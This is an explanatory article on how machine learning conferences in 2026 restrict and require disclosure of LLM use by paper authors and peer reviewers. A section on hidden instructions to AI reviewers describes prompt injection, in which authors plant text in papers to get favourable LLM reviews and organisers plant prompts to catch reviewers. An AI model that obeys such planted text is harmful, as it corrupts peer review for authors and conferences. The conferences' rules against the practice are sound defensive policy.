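# How AI conferences restrict the use of large language models in papers and peer reviews

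## Conference peer review and the restrictions reported in February 2026

At annual artificial intelligence conferences, researchers present papers that other researchers have already judged in a process called peer review. Since 2023 the organisers have been writing rules on large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which produce text in answer to instructions. The rules cover the use of LLMs both by authors to help write papers and by reviewers to help judge them. Some conferences ban reviewers from using LLMs at all, while others permit certain uses or mainly ask people to declare how they used them. The subject reached general readers in February 2026, when the Financial Times reported that leading conferences had rushed to restrict LLMs after a surge of low-quality AI-generated work.

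Most of the events concern the leading general conferences in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. These conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

### From submission to decision

In many sciences a conference talk is a preview, and the paper that counts comes out later in a journal. Computer scientists mostly skip the journal. As Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, explain, reviewers at conferences such as ICML read full papers rather than abstracts, the conference is where publication ends, and researchers often rank it level with a journal or above. (Their study is of ICML 2026, and the four people who ran that conference's paper selection are among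 its authors.)

Acceptance is therefore valuable. The ICLR organisers began their explanation of the 2027 submission policies with the purposes of peer review. It picks out the findings that deserve wide attention from more work than anyone could read, and it pushes authors to make their results sound before showing them to others. It also helps outsiders identify research they can rely on, and gives institutions an early signal for decisions about jobs, tenure, grants and computing time.

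AISTATS's *Call for Papers* gives the review schedule for the 2027 International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics, a mid-sized meeting. Authors registered an abstract by 29 September 2026 and uploaded the full paper by 6 October. Reviewers had from 15 October to 5 November to write their reviews. Authors received the reviews on 16 November, could write a rebuttal, and then had until 3 December to discuss the paper with the reviewers. Decisions follow on 20 January 2027, and the conference takes place in Montreal in May.

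ICML 2026 did the same on a far larger scale, with 24,661 papers. Kim and colleagues report that it had four program chairs, 251 senior area chairs, 1,728 area chairs and 17,886 reviewers. The reviewers read and scored the papers. Each area chair, a senior researcher, oversaw the reviews of about fourteen papers. Area chairs found and managed the reviewers, checked the quality of their reviews, led their discussion, summarized it in a "meta-review" and recommended a decision. Senior area chairs handled the borderline cases. The program chairs, who run a conference's selection of papers and set its rules for that year, settled the final list. They accepted 6,552 papers, or 26.6%.

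Reviewers and authors do not know each other's names during review, which helps prevent collusion and harassment. At ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that handles the reviewing, and released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. According to ICLR's retrospective on that year, reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment began arriving immediately. The program chairs froze the discussion, reset every score to what it was before the rebuttals, and gave each paper a new area chair.

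Reviewing is unpaid, and *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) points out that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of it on top of their own work. At ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, an average of a little over four each. Complaints about the quality of reviews are older than LLMs. According to an opinion piece in Inside Higher Ed, reviews at the top machine learning conferences had always been bad, often a few lines long, and many reviewers had never written a paper.

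Volunteers alone would not fill a committee of 18,000, so conferences also use reciprocal reviewers, who must review other submissions in return for having their own paper considered. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) required every submission to have one qualified reciprocal reviewer nominated, and anyone submitting four or more papers to serve in some role. The penalty for failing to do so was desk rejection, in which organisers reject a paper for breaking the rules, whatever its scientific merit. Usually the breach is in the paper itself, as when ICLR 2026 desk-rejected 779 submissions for faults of procedure or content. At ICML, though, reviewers who neglected their duties or cheated could have all their own papers rejected. Reciprocal reviewers therefore risked losing months of work, while organisers had little power to penalise pure volunteers. Organisers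 later used this threat to punish forbidden LLM use.

### What the Financial Times reported

On 1 February 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC published a detailed retelling of Melissa Heikkilä's Financial Times article on its news pages, titled *Researchers say AI “slop” is distorting science, push for mandatory disclosure* (2026). "Slop" is the common term for AI output produced in bulk with little care. According to the retelling, weak papers and low-effort reviews had clogged the major conferences, and organisers had reacted.

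A Stanford University study found signs of LLM use in up to 22% of computer science papers. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined ICLR's submissions and reviews and estimated that 21% of the reviews were written entirely by LLMs. In November 2025, ICLR reviewers flagged a paper as probably AI-generated, although its scores put it in the top 17%. In January 2026, GPTZero, another detection company, reported more than 100 errors of the kind LLMs make across 50 papers presented at NeurIPS. According to Fortune (2026), GPTZero found them with software that flagged any reference it could not match to a real publication, and a member of staff then checked every flag by hand.

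The researchers Heikkilä named had differing views. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, of the University of California, Berkeley, found it ironic that the field was so keen to bring AI to other sciences while its own use of AI threw it into chaos. Hany Farid, also at Berkeley, asked why society should trust scientists who publish papers that are simply wrong. Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University who chairs the computer science section of the preprint repository arXiv, said the usual warning signs were invented references and incorrect figures, but he also credited language tools with making papers from China better written. Kevin Weil, head of science at OpenAI, said the tools speed up work but people still have to check their output.

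The article, as retold, covers the rules of only one conference, ICLR. Authors who hid extensive LLM use risked rejection, and reviewers who submitted poor AI-generated reviews risked having their own papers rejected. In the retelling, ICLR updated these rules "as concerns grew", after the events of November and January, but that order is misleading. When ICLR's program chairs answered the complaints in November 2025, in ICLR's response to LLM-generated papers and reviews, they were applying an already published policy that required people to disclose LLM use and take responsibility for the result. The retelling doesn't mention ICML, which was about to try two different reviewing rules side by side. It also doesn't cover how often detection software wrongly flags text as AI-generated, noting only that no shared standard for detection exists. The largest round of punishments came six weeks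 after the article.

### How much of the growth came before LLMs

Conference submissions have risen sharply. ICML received 6,538 in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, nearly four times as many. ICLR received about 11,600 in 2025, 19,525 in 2026 and about 60,000 for its 2027 meeting. The 2027 figure comes from the computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra (2026), who in October shared a table by the researcher Denny Zhou under the heading that ICLR 2027 had drawn more submissions than all earlier years combined. The table starts with 67 papers in 2013 and ends at 55,972, which must be the running total through 2026, given ICLR's own count for that year. ICLR submissions roughly tripled from 2026 to 2027, though these figures somewhat overstate the increase, since 19,525 counts only valid, correctly formatted submissions and 60,000 is a round figure from two weeks after the deadline.

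Submissions to other conferences also rose. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about double the year before, and Verma notes that it tripled its program committee to 28,000 people to cope. According to the Financial Times figures, submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 17,491 in 2024 and 21,575 in 2025.

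ICML 2023 is a usable baseline for submissions before LLM writing tools, because authors submitted to it in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, when few could have relied on it much. It received about a quarter as many submissions as ICML 2026. *How AI slop is causing a crisis in computer science*, Briefly's digest of a report in Nature, says ICML 2026 received more than twice as many submissions as ICML 2025, so over two thirds of the increase since 2023 came between 2025 and 2026.

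If LLMs began to affect submissions later, ordinary growth explains more of the rise. ICLR's program chairs wrote that much of the rise came before AI tools could contribute substantively to research rather than just help with wording. NeurIPS submissions grew by 85% between 2020 and 2024, which fits that view. The field was attracting people quickly, and jobs in it were becoming harder to get. LLMs then made each researcher more prolific, by as much as 89.3% according to research in Science that Briefly cites. Even an increase of that size, measured with tools from 2025 and earlier, would not triple a conference's submissions in a year. None of these counts separates new researchers from extra papers per researcher, so the share due to LLMs remains a guess, but steady growth in the field does not explain well what happened in 2026.

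The kind of papers behind the growth matters to the organisers as much as their number. Reciprocal reviewing should cope with any number of papers as long as each has an author qualified to review, because each paper then supplies a reviewer. About 20% of ICLR 2026 submissions had no qualified author, and the chairs expected a much higher share for 2027. They also reported that such papers accounted for much of the recent rise in submissions across machine learning conferences. They therefore capped the number of papers an author may submit, and the cap was already in force when the 60,000 papers were submitted.

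### Ban, limited use or disclosure

Some AI conferences had banned reviewers from using LLMs by February 2026, though a reader of that month's headlines could easily conclude that the bans were broader. Kim and colleagues collected the reviewing rules of conferences and a few journals for 2025 and 2026 and sorted them into four groups. The table below merges two of these groups, which differ only in how much LLM help a reviewer may use.

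| Kind of rule | What a reviewer may do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Use no LLM at any stage | ICML 2025, AISTATS 2026, CVPR 2026 |
| Limited use | Polish wording; at some venues, also get help with understanding concepts or background | CHI, FAccT, NeurIPS 2025, ACL Rolling Review |
| Disclosure | Use an LLM, provided the reviewer declares it and answers for the result | ICLR 2026, COLM 2026 |

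(CVPR is a computer vision conference, CHI covers human-computer interaction, and FAccT deals with fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. ACL Rolling Review handles papers for conferences on language processing, and COLM is a conference on language models.)

ICML 2026 belongs in two rows because its reviewers worked under two different policies. Some followed a no-LLM policy, which the organisers called Policy A or the conservative policy, and others followed a limited-use policy, called Policy B or the permissive policy. Every policy in the survey required reviewers to reach their own judgement, take responsibility for what they submitted, and keep confidential papers away from tools that might leak them. The confidentiality requirement can make a mild rule strict, because a reviewer who may use a chatbot to understand a concept but may not show it the paper gets much less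 help from it.

Authors had more freedom than reviewers. The program chairs of NeurIPS 2025 told authors they were welcome to use "any tool that is suitable for preparing high-quality papers and research", and asked them to describe an LLM's role if it was part of the method. FAccT was stricter and, until its 2026 meeting, prohibited LLM-generated text in papers, except for declared help with grammar, formatting and fluency.

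The conferences also did not all change their rules in the same direction. AISTATS let reviewers use LLMs for language help in 2025, banned reviewers from using them in 2026, and for 2027 is sending every author an AI-written review along with the human ones. ICML went from a complete ban on reviewers' use in 2025 to its two policies in 2026. "Rushed to restrict" describes AISTATS in 2026 fairly well, but not ICML, which was loosening its rule when the article came out.

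### From the first restriction to late 2026

- Early 2023: ICML restricted LLM-written text in papers. Its organisers planned no detection software and, as The Decoder reported, meant to handle any suspicion the way they handled plagiarism.
- May 2024: NeurIPS was still considering whether to set up a committee on LLMs in reviewing, a spokesperson told Semafor. Some conferences' guidelines did not explicitly forbid reviewers to put manuscripts through an LLM.
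- July 2025: ICML, whose reviewers could not use LLMs to produce reviews that year, declared it misconduct for authors to hide instructions in a paper in the hope of a favourable LLM review. Willison (2025) reproduced the statement, in which the organisers accepted hidden instructions meant to catch reviewers using LLMs.
- November 2025: ICLR's program chairs responded to complaints about AI-generated papers and reviews. In the same month ICML's organisers surveyed past reviewers before writing their two policies.
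- March 2026: ICML desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of its submissions, because 398 reciprocal reviewers had broken the LLM rules they had agreed to. Shah, Gorman and Kamath (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, announced the decision.
- The NeurIPS 2026 review cycle: the organisers barred reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots and hid instructions in the papers to catch those who did, which drew the protests in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. NeurIPS also screened its track for position papers, which argue for a viewpoint, for AI-written text.
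- September 2026: ICLR's chairs, following ICML and NeurIPS, offered authors free feedback from an AI tool before the deadline. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026), in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, promised that reviewers would never see it.
- October 2026: FAccT dropped its prohibition. For 2027, wrote Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, authors may use generative AI to create content if they disclose it and take full responsibility.
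- November 2026: ICLR released the first reviews of its 2027 submissions, and complaints about them followed within days, as the Chinese technology site Sina Tech reported in 新浪科技's *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026).

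## What authors may do with an LLM

Almost every conference lets authors use an LLM to correct their grammar. Conferences disagree about whether an LLM may draft the text and whether authors must report its help. In 2026, FAccT prohibited LLM-drafted introductions, ICLR allowed them if authors declared them, and CVPR allowed them without a declaration.

### Bans on generated text

In its 2023 call for papers, published soon after ChatGPT's release, ICML prohibited LLM-generated text unless the authors were presenting it as part of an experiment. The organisers then explained that authors could still use an LLM to edit or polish their own sentences.

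FAccT's 2026 ban made the same distinction, with an exception for declared help with language and formatting. The guide for authors required every paper to include a statement naming any AI tools used and the tasks they supported, and authors who had used no AI also had to include a statement (FAccT, 2026). Failure to disclose was grounds for desk rejection. The submission form also had a box for confirming that the paper included the statement (FAccT, 2025).

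This ban is stricter than the policy of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the large professional society that FAccT belongs to and that publishes the papers of many computing conferences. ACM's authorship policy let authors create content with generative AI if they fully disclosed it (ACM, 2023). FAccT gave "the values of the conference" as its reason for the stricter rule.

AICCSA, a smaller conference on computer systems and applications, has a milder rule for 2026. Its *Policy on Using Large Language Models* bars authors from having an LLM produce an entire section, most of a manuscript, or "significant components" of one. They may use an LLM to improve their language, speed up coding, find related work and get comments on ideas. A single generated paragraph is presumably fine, but the policy doesn't define how many paragraphs make a significant component.

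### ICLR's two rules

In 2026, ICLR allowed authors to use LLMs for any kind of text, but required them to disclose any use and held them responsible for everything they submitted. The program chairs based both rules on the conference's existing Code of Ethics, which already required researchers to acknowledge all contributions and not to make false or misleading claims. The Code also set the penalties, including desk rejection.

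Authors had to disclose any use of an LLM in both the paper and the submission form, whether they used it to fix grammar, draft whole sections, generate research ideas, write experiment code or analyse results. If an LLM put a substantial falsehood or a plagiarised passage into the paper, this counted as a violation by the authors. The chairs allowed research produced entirely by an LLM, as long as a human author was accountable for it.

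Disclosures weren't very informative when any LLM use required one, because authors had to disclose a few corrected commas as well as experiments designed by an LLM. For 2027, ICLR made the requirement depend on the task. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires disclosure when an LLM helped to propose hypotheses, design experiments, prove a mathematical claim, generate synthetic data or interpret results. It only recommends disclosure when an LLM helped to draft parts of the paper, edit it for readability or search the literature. Every paper must have a disclosure section, which doesn't count towards the page limit.

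Disclosure is mostly required for help with research and only encouraged for help with prose, but some of the sorting is odd. An author who writes a paper in Chinese and has an LLM translate it must say so, while an author who has an LLM draft the introduction is only encouraged to. Authors must also disclose LLM help with implementing methods, but not with creating or editing software code, although in machine learning these are often the same work.

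### Permission without disclosure

By 2026 ICML had dropped its ban and let authors use LLMs to assist in writing or research if they took full responsibility for the content. It did not accept an LLM as an author. It encouraged authors to explain notable uses in their research methods but did not require it.

According to ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, a submitted paper is "entirely written by the authors". Read literally, that would bring back the 2023 ban, but the organisers probably had plagiarism in mind, because the sentence comes under the heading of originality and citations, just before a demand that authors cite or quote any work they take from others. The call for papers is the better guide because it deals with LLMs specifically.

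For ICML, Agarwal and colleagues listed submitting low-quality AI-generated content as an abuse of peer review, alongside collusion. They warned that organisers might desk-reject every paper by any author of an offending submission. They did not define "low-quality", which leaves organisers a lot of discretion.

CVPR had the simplest rule for 2026. Authors could use any tools they found productive, but they were responsible for any misrepresentation, factual error or plagiarism in the result, even if an LLM had introduced it. Reviewers who found inaccuracies were to respond as they usually would. NeurIPS had much the same policy in 2025.

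CVPR has since added a disclosure rule for 2027. Authors must include a short statement describing any use of generative AI in the research or writing, or stating that there was none. CVPR will desk-reject papers without this statement.

Under the policy ACM revised in May 2026, authors no longer have to disclose AI help with writing, but must describe in detail any AI they used in the research itself, including for code, data and figures. SIGCSE TS, a conference on computer science education, quotes the revised text in its *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*. The 2026 *AI Usage Policy* of ISMIR, a conference on music and computing, doesn't require authors to declare spellchecking, grammar suggestions or editing. But they must declare if they used an LLM to write or structure their literature review, because ISMIR considers the literature review part of a paper's scientific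 rigour.

### Four cases

Four cases make the differences easier to see. In the first, an author has an LLM correct the grammar of a finished draft. In the second, a researcher who isn't fluent in English writes the paper in another language and has an LLM translate it. In the third, an author has an LLM draft a section from notes. In the fourth, an AI agent, a system that carries out a long task by itself, does the research and writes the paper.

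| Conference | Grammar correction | Translation | Section drafted from notes | Paper produced by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT 2026 | Yes, if declared | Unclear | No | No |
| AICCSA 2026 | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| ICLR 2026 | Yes, if declared | Yes, if declared | Yes, if declared | Yes, if declared and a human author answers for it |
| ICML 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| CVPR 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

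Any ban on generated text is hard to apply to translation, because the researcher has done all the thinking and written every sentence in another language, but the LLM supplies every English word. FAccT's guide for 2026 didn't mention translation. ACM's 2023 policy, which FAccT said its own rule built on, grouped translation with spellchecking as help that authors need not disclose. An author could therefore argue that a translation is only help with fluency, while a strict reviewer could call it generated text. This uncertainty affects the people with most to gain from the tools, such as the Chinese researchers whose writing Dietterich thought had improved.

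The two bans differ from the other rules in how they treat a section that an LLM drafts from an author's notes. None of the five conferences distinguishes between detailed and sparse notes, although the level of detail determines how much of the content comes from the author. The notes might supply every claim, number and step of the argument, or only a topic, and the resulting sections could look much alike.

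Whether an agent's paper is acceptable depends on what makes someone an author. ACM's 2023 policy required every author to have made a substantial intellectual contribution. ICML says the author list should contain exactly the people who contributed significantly to the research. If an agent did all the work, no person meets that test and the agent can't be listed, so nobody could properly submit the paper. ICLR requires a human author for accountability, so a person who only checked the paper and vouched for it could apparently be listed as the author. CVPR allows any productive tool, which seems to include an agent, though its wording assumes that a person is preparing the paper.

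### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Hiding text in a paper to win a favourable LLM review is a form of prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an LLM will process. ICML declared such hidden text misconduct in 2025, and ICLR, ICML and CVPR all prohibited it for 2026. It can only help the authors if a reviewer gives the paper to an LLM, which many conferences forbid.

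ICLR treated hidden text that asks an LLM for a positive review as collusion, which in peer review normally means that an author and a reviewer secretly arrange a good review. The chairs based this on their second rule, which makes reviewers as responsible for a review they have an LLM write as for one they write themselves. If the hidden text works, an author has asked for a positive review and a reviewer has provided one, so ICLR holds both responsible. If it doesn't work, the author has still attempted collusion. CVPR also called the practice a collusion attempt.

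Hiding text in a paper is not quite like ordinary collusion, because the author and reviewer never agreed to anything and the reviewer may not know the text exists. The reviewer's fault is submitting an LLM's judgement without checking it, which ICLR could punish anyway. The collusion label fits the author better, because the author has asked for a favourable review whether or not anyone acts on the request. The author therefore can't argue that only a careless reviewer would have been fooled. ICLR also had precedents for treating collusion as a breach of its Code of Ethics, so it didn't need to invent a new offence.

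If a paper contains hidden instructions, ICML's organisers may desk-reject every submission that names any of its authors, even if some of them knew nothing about the instructions. Agarwal and colleagues directed this warning at the leaders of research groups. A professor named on ten submissions could have all ten rejected because one student added a line to one of them, and the co-authors on the other nine would have their papers rejected too. The threat gives senior researchers a strong reason to check papers submitted under their names, but it does so by punishing people who did nothing wrong.

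### The dispute over AI-written prose

The main practical argument for limiting AI prose is that reviewers have to spend their time checking it. Writing a paper used to take much longer than reviewing one, so authors had a reason not to submit work they didn't believe in. An LLM eliminates most of the writing time, but reviewing takes as long as before.

In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) describes handling 42 papers as a program committee member for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. At least 12 were of low quality and relied heavily on AI. Six of these were bad enough to dismiss without consulting anyone, but the other six were harder to spot. SODA's reviewers don't have to read past the first ten pages, and one paper received positive scores from experts who had read its polished opening and not noticed that the later proofs had no substance. Another submission's authors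 admitted in their rebuttal that they had never read it. They were testing whether generated papers could get past human referees, and planned to use the referees' comments to train their system.

The figure of 12 in 42 comes from one person's share of the papers at one conference, and Kretschmer couldn't tell who had sent the anonymous submissions. If the proportion was similar across the conference, reviewers lost a lot of time. SODA received about 50% more submissions than expected, and Kretschmer suspects that papers like these account for the increase.

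A second argument concerns accountability for a paper's claims. Reviewers normally assume that the authors chose each claim deliberately and are ready to defend it. *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, a public pledge, is based on the idea that heavily AI-generated prose weakens this assumption. A reviewer who questions a strange claim in such a paper may be the first person to have thought about it. Reviewers who take the pledge decline to review papers whose prose appears predominantly AI-generated.

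The pledge is more modest than a ban. Its supporters accept that AI prose is an imperfect sign of how involved the authors were, and don't want papers accepted or rejected on that evidence alone. They would prefer conferences to establish that authors are accountable for a paper before sending it to reviewers. STOC, a conference on the theory of computing, is trying one way to do this for 2027 by telling reviewers the authors' names, partly on the grounds that authors should be willing to stand behind their work.

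*ACM’s New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026) takes the opposing view that conferences should judge papers by their quality, however the authors produced the text. Its author is a future co-chair of RecSys, ACM's conference on recommender systems. On this view, reviewers should ask whether the claims are correct, the evidence is sound, the methods are reproducible and the citations are real. Authors are responsible for everything in their papers and can't blame an LLM for errors, just as they couldn't blame Excel. The co-chair also argues that a ban on AI writing is hard to enforce and rewards people who conceal it, and would therefore oppose even a narrower ban, such as the one NeurIPS introduced for position papers.

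The co-chair also objects to most disclosure, because a reader who learns that the authors used ChatGPT to improve their writing can't tell whether it removed typos or invented a citation. For research that depends heavily on AI, the co-chair recommends in the post that others be able to inspect detailed logs of prompts, code changes, failed runs and discarded results. An AI wrote most of the post, which took about an hour instead of a day or more.

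The co-chair concedes that AI writing will bring more papers, many of them bad, and that polished bad papers are worse because reviewers take longer to find their flaws. This grants most of the argument that AI writing burdens reviewers, since judging papers by quality requires reviewers and conferences are short of them. But a ban on AI prose saves reviewers' time only if organisers can recognise such prose before review begins, and it also excludes sound results written up by an LLM.

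Kretschmer wants conferences to require detailed disclosure of LLM use rather than ban it. SODA 2027 already had a disclosure rule, but Kretschmer considered it too vague to be useful. Authors who broke it were rarely disciplined, and few well-intentioned authors gave enough detail to help a reviewer.

Disclosing AI use may also hurt authors. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* cites a controlled experiment by Li and colleagues, in which disclosing AI assistance lowered manuscripts' average quality ratings and made evaluators disagree more. Both effects were strongest when the AI had generated content rather than made minor edits. The paper also examines 15 policy documents from ten publishers and conferences, and finds that they specify authors' duties well but rarely give reviewers guidance on how to interpret a disclosure fairly. Authors who expect lower ratings have a reason not to disclose,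 especially if nobody can prove they used AI.

Some organisers try to limit the number of papers instead of regulating their wording, using rules on overlap that they can enforce without knowing who or what wrote the text. ICML 2026 targeted "thinly sliced contributions", many submissions with small variations on one theme, which generative AI makes easier to produce. An author's simultaneous submissions count as prior work for one another, so papers on related topics must cite and discuss each other. If they don't, organisers may reject all of them. EACL, a European conference on language processing, adopted a similar policy for 2027 together with ACL Rolling Review, as part of a response to irresponsible AI use. An author's papers may not overlap in their stated contributions. EACL also refers authors to the guidelines on generative assistance in *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill,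 Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024).

### Why FAccT replaced its ban

Enforcing FAccT's ban took up some reviewers' time. The 2026 conference received a record 985 submissions, 21% more than the year before, and had 640 reviewers, fewer than the program chairs had hoped for. In reflections published in June, the program chairs reported that some reviewers and area chairs had suspected undisclosed LLM use, and that some of them had then spent time enforcing the AI policy rather than engaging with the substance of the paper (FAccT, 2026). The program chairs called this "a difficult and unpleasant role".

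The chairs attributed the ban to ACM, writing that its policies at the time did not permit LLMs to write text at all. That was a mistake, since ACM's 2023 policy permitted it with disclosure. FAccT had added the ban itself and could remove it without waiting for ACM. The chairs advised their successors to keep the disclosure statements and develop a systematic way to handle suspected violations, but they didn't propose removing the ban.

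In August, FAccT (2026) updated its guide for 2027 authors and kept the ban. It added that authors were "non-delegably responsible" for their papers, meaning that they could not transfer that responsibility to an AI system or share it with one. By 15 October, Jacobs and colleagues had replaced the ban with a rule requiring authors to disclose substantive uses, including generating ideas. They said they wanted to align more closely with ACM's policy. The trouble with enforcement in 2026 probably contributed too, since the previous chairs had recently complained about it.

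FAccT's new rule is closer to ACM's 2023 policy than to the May 2026 revision, which does not require authors to disclose AI help with writing. FAccT thus remains stricter than ACM, its parent society. In 2027, reviewers will find it as hard as before to prove that a paper contains undisclosed AI text, but authors who use an LLM to draft a section can now say so without breaking the rules.

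## What reviewers may do with an LLM

CVPR 2026 let authors use any tool they found productive but banned reviewers from using LLMs. It reasoned that a review must represent the reviewer's own opinion, and that pasting a submission into a chatbot such as ChatGPT breaches confidentiality because these chatbots collect conversations to improve their models. ECCV, a European computer vision conference, gave the same reasons in almost the same words.

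A reviewer who runs a model on their own computer keeps the paper confidential, but the model can still supply opinions the reviewer never formed. Asking a chatbot to fix the grammar of a finished review leaves the opinions unchanged, but it sends text about an unpublished paper to the company behind the chatbot. A conference therefore has to decide both which services reviewers may use and which tasks they may use them for.

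### Which services keep a paper confidential

In its submission policies, ECCV tells authors that it has instructed everyone handling papers not to upload them to LLMs. Reviewers also may not use a paper's ideas in their own research and must destroy their copies afterwards, because most submissions will not appear in the proceedings. Their authors will probably revise them and submit them elsewhere, and some authors' employers still consider the work secret.

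ACM treats more than a paper's text as confidential, including its title, abstract, reference list and the fact that it was submitted. The content of reviews is also confidential, so before asking an ordinary chatbot to improve the language of a review, the reviewer must remove everything that could identify the paper, its authors or the reviewer. This is hard to do with a good review because it discusses the details of one particular paper.

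ACM makes an exception for services that promise to keep uploaded material confidential, such as enterprise versions of LLMs. Reviewers have to find out whether a service stores their text or trains on it, and should not use the service if they are unsure. ICML's limited-use policy for 2026 accepted any "privacy-compliant" tool, meaning one that doesn't train on users' data and limits how long it keeps that data. The table shows which services a reviewer could give a submission to.

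| Service | ICML 2026, limited-use policy | ACM | CVPR and ECCV 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that trains on conversations | No | No | No |
| Personal subscription with training switched off | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Enterprise subscription | Yes | Yes, if it promises confidentiality | No |
| Model on the reviewer's own computer | Yes | Probably | No |

It is unclear whether ACM's rule allows reviewers to use a personal LLM subscription, because a company can promise not to train on a conversation and still store it or let staff read it. ICML accepted such subscriptions, though it admitted that its definition was an oversimplification.

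Other venues word the duty differently. ACL Rolling Review bars reviewers from giving confidential information to outside services that may retain and use it. In 2026, CHI's *Guide to Reviewing Papers* said reviewers "should" avoid sharing unpublished content with tools that might compromise confidentiality, and CHI changed this to "must" for 2027. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook 2026* forbids sharing submissions with "any unsanctioned LLMs", which could permit sanctioned ones. NeurIPS had built its own LLM interface into OpenReview for an experiment with reviewers. With such a tool, the organisers choose the service, so reviewers don't have to interpret a company's privacy terms.

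Organisers can't see which LLM services reviewers use on their own. The ICML organisers conceded in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) that they could not realistically enforce the privacy requirement and would trust reviewers, as they always had with confidentiality. In a survey after the review process ended, reviewers who had used LLMs specified the type of access for 333 of the tools they named. According to Kim and colleagues, 59% of these were standard versions and only 16% were enterprise or university versions. A standard subscription could comply with ICML's rule if the reviewer had switched off training on their data, but the survey answers didn't show whether they had.

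### Four kinds of rule

Besides bans and disclosure rules, Kim and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limited use, one covering help with language only and the other also covering help with background and concepts. This classification mostly matches the venues' own pages, but several rules are looser or less consistent than their category suggests.

AISTATS 2026 had the clearest ban on reviewers using LLMs. Its *Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) prohibit generative AI in reviewing and forbid entering any content from a submission or review into such a tool. Reviewers also had to confirm on the review form that they had written the review themselves.

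CVPR and ECCV banned LLMs "in any part of the reviewing process", but made exceptions in their answers to reviewers' questions. Reviewers could use an LLM for background research and to check short phrases, and CVPR explicitly allowed LLM-based grammar checkers. Reviewers could not share substantial content from the paper or the review with an LLM, even one they ran themselves, so they could not use one to translate a review.

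One of ECCV's exceptions let reviewers check a phrase with an LLM, but its policy on irresponsible reviewing covered any review "generated by or assisted by" one, and ECCV could desk-reject all the reviewer's papers as a penalty. CVPR's equivalent policy covered only reviews that an LLM had generated or "substantially assisted". ECCV seems unlikely to punish someone for checking a phrase, but a cautious reviewer would have had reason to avoid LLMs altogether.

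CHI did not prohibit reviewers from using editing and proofreading tools, provided that they checked the results and kept the paper confidential. It warned that LLMs are prone to "producing plausible sounding garbage". Kim and colleagues write that ACM venues such as CHI prohibit sharing paper content with LLMs, but ACM's own guidance lets reviewers use a confidential enterprise service to draft or polish a review. CHI's guide links to that guidance, so a CHI reviewer could reasonably argue that drafting was acceptable.

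FAccT (2026) set a stricter standard than ACM. Reviewers could use AI tools to check the language of a review they had written, or to translate it, but could not upload any part of the submission. CVPR and ECCV prohibited such translation. The difference matters most to reviewers who think through a paper in another language and would otherwise have to write their technical arguments in English without help.

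ACL Rolling Review allows tools that help reviewers check proofs, according to Kim and colleagues. But it treats LLM-written reviews as unacceptable in quality, along with extremely short or unprofessional ones. In the worst cases, reviewers may lose the right to submit papers in the next round.

**Disclosure.** At ICLR and COLM in 2026, reviewers had to disclose even cosmetic use of LLMs. ICLR applied its two rules for authors, disclosure and responsibility, to reviewers and to area chairs writing meta-reviews. It did not explicitly forbid reviewers from having an LLM write a whole review, but the program chairs warned that reviewers would be responsible for any falsehood in it and that exposing the paper to an unsafe service would breach the Code of Ethics. Read literally, the rules allowed a reviewer to generate a review with a private model, provided the review was accurate and the reviewer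 disclosed the LLM use. ICLR thus relied on reviewers' fear of being responsible for errors to keep them involved.

### ICML's two policies

ICML 2026's Policy A prohibited LLMs at every stage, except for "inadvertent use" through tools that people don't normally think of as LLMs, such as search engines and spell checkers.

Policy B, the limited-use policy, let reviewers give the paper to a privacy-compliant LLM and ask it to clarify passages, explain background concepts, find related work and polish the finished review. They could not ask it to:

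- summarise the paper
- judge its quality or significance, or identify its strengths and weaknesses
- suggest key points, an outline or questions for the authors
- write the review.

ICML also recommended a workflow under Policy B. The reviewer reads the paper, asking the LLM about the mathematics and related work along the way. The reviewer then writes the summary, the strengths and weaknesses, the questions, and an overall judgement with three main reasons, all without using the LLM. Finally, the reviewer has the LLM polish the text and checks that it hasn't embellished or invented anything.

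Under both policies, reviewers had to read the whole body of the paper and take responsibility for everything in the review. They also had to affirm on each review form that they had followed their assigned policy. Reviewers of position papers could not choose a policy and all worked under a ban on LLM use.

The two policies came out of a consultation in late 2025. Some senior researchers had told the organisers that earlier bans were unrealistic. Others had stressed that when reviewers delegate their work, it damages the quality of reviews and authors' trust. The organisers wanted to keep human assessment central, accommodate the way reviewers already worked, and respect authors who didn't want an LLM to process their papers. They concluded that any single rule would alienate a large part of the field.

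The organisers tested the idea in two anonymous surveys of people who had reviewed for ICML 2025. The first went to 1,100 reviewers, and 150 replied. Its stricter option still allowed some LLM use, and several respondents asked why there was no complete ban. The organisers therefore sent a second survey, which included a ban as an option, to 500 other reviewers, and 74 replied. As reviewers, about 40% of these respondents strongly preferred the ban and about 30% strongly preferred limited use. As authors, they split roughly evenly between requiring Policy A and allowing Policy B.

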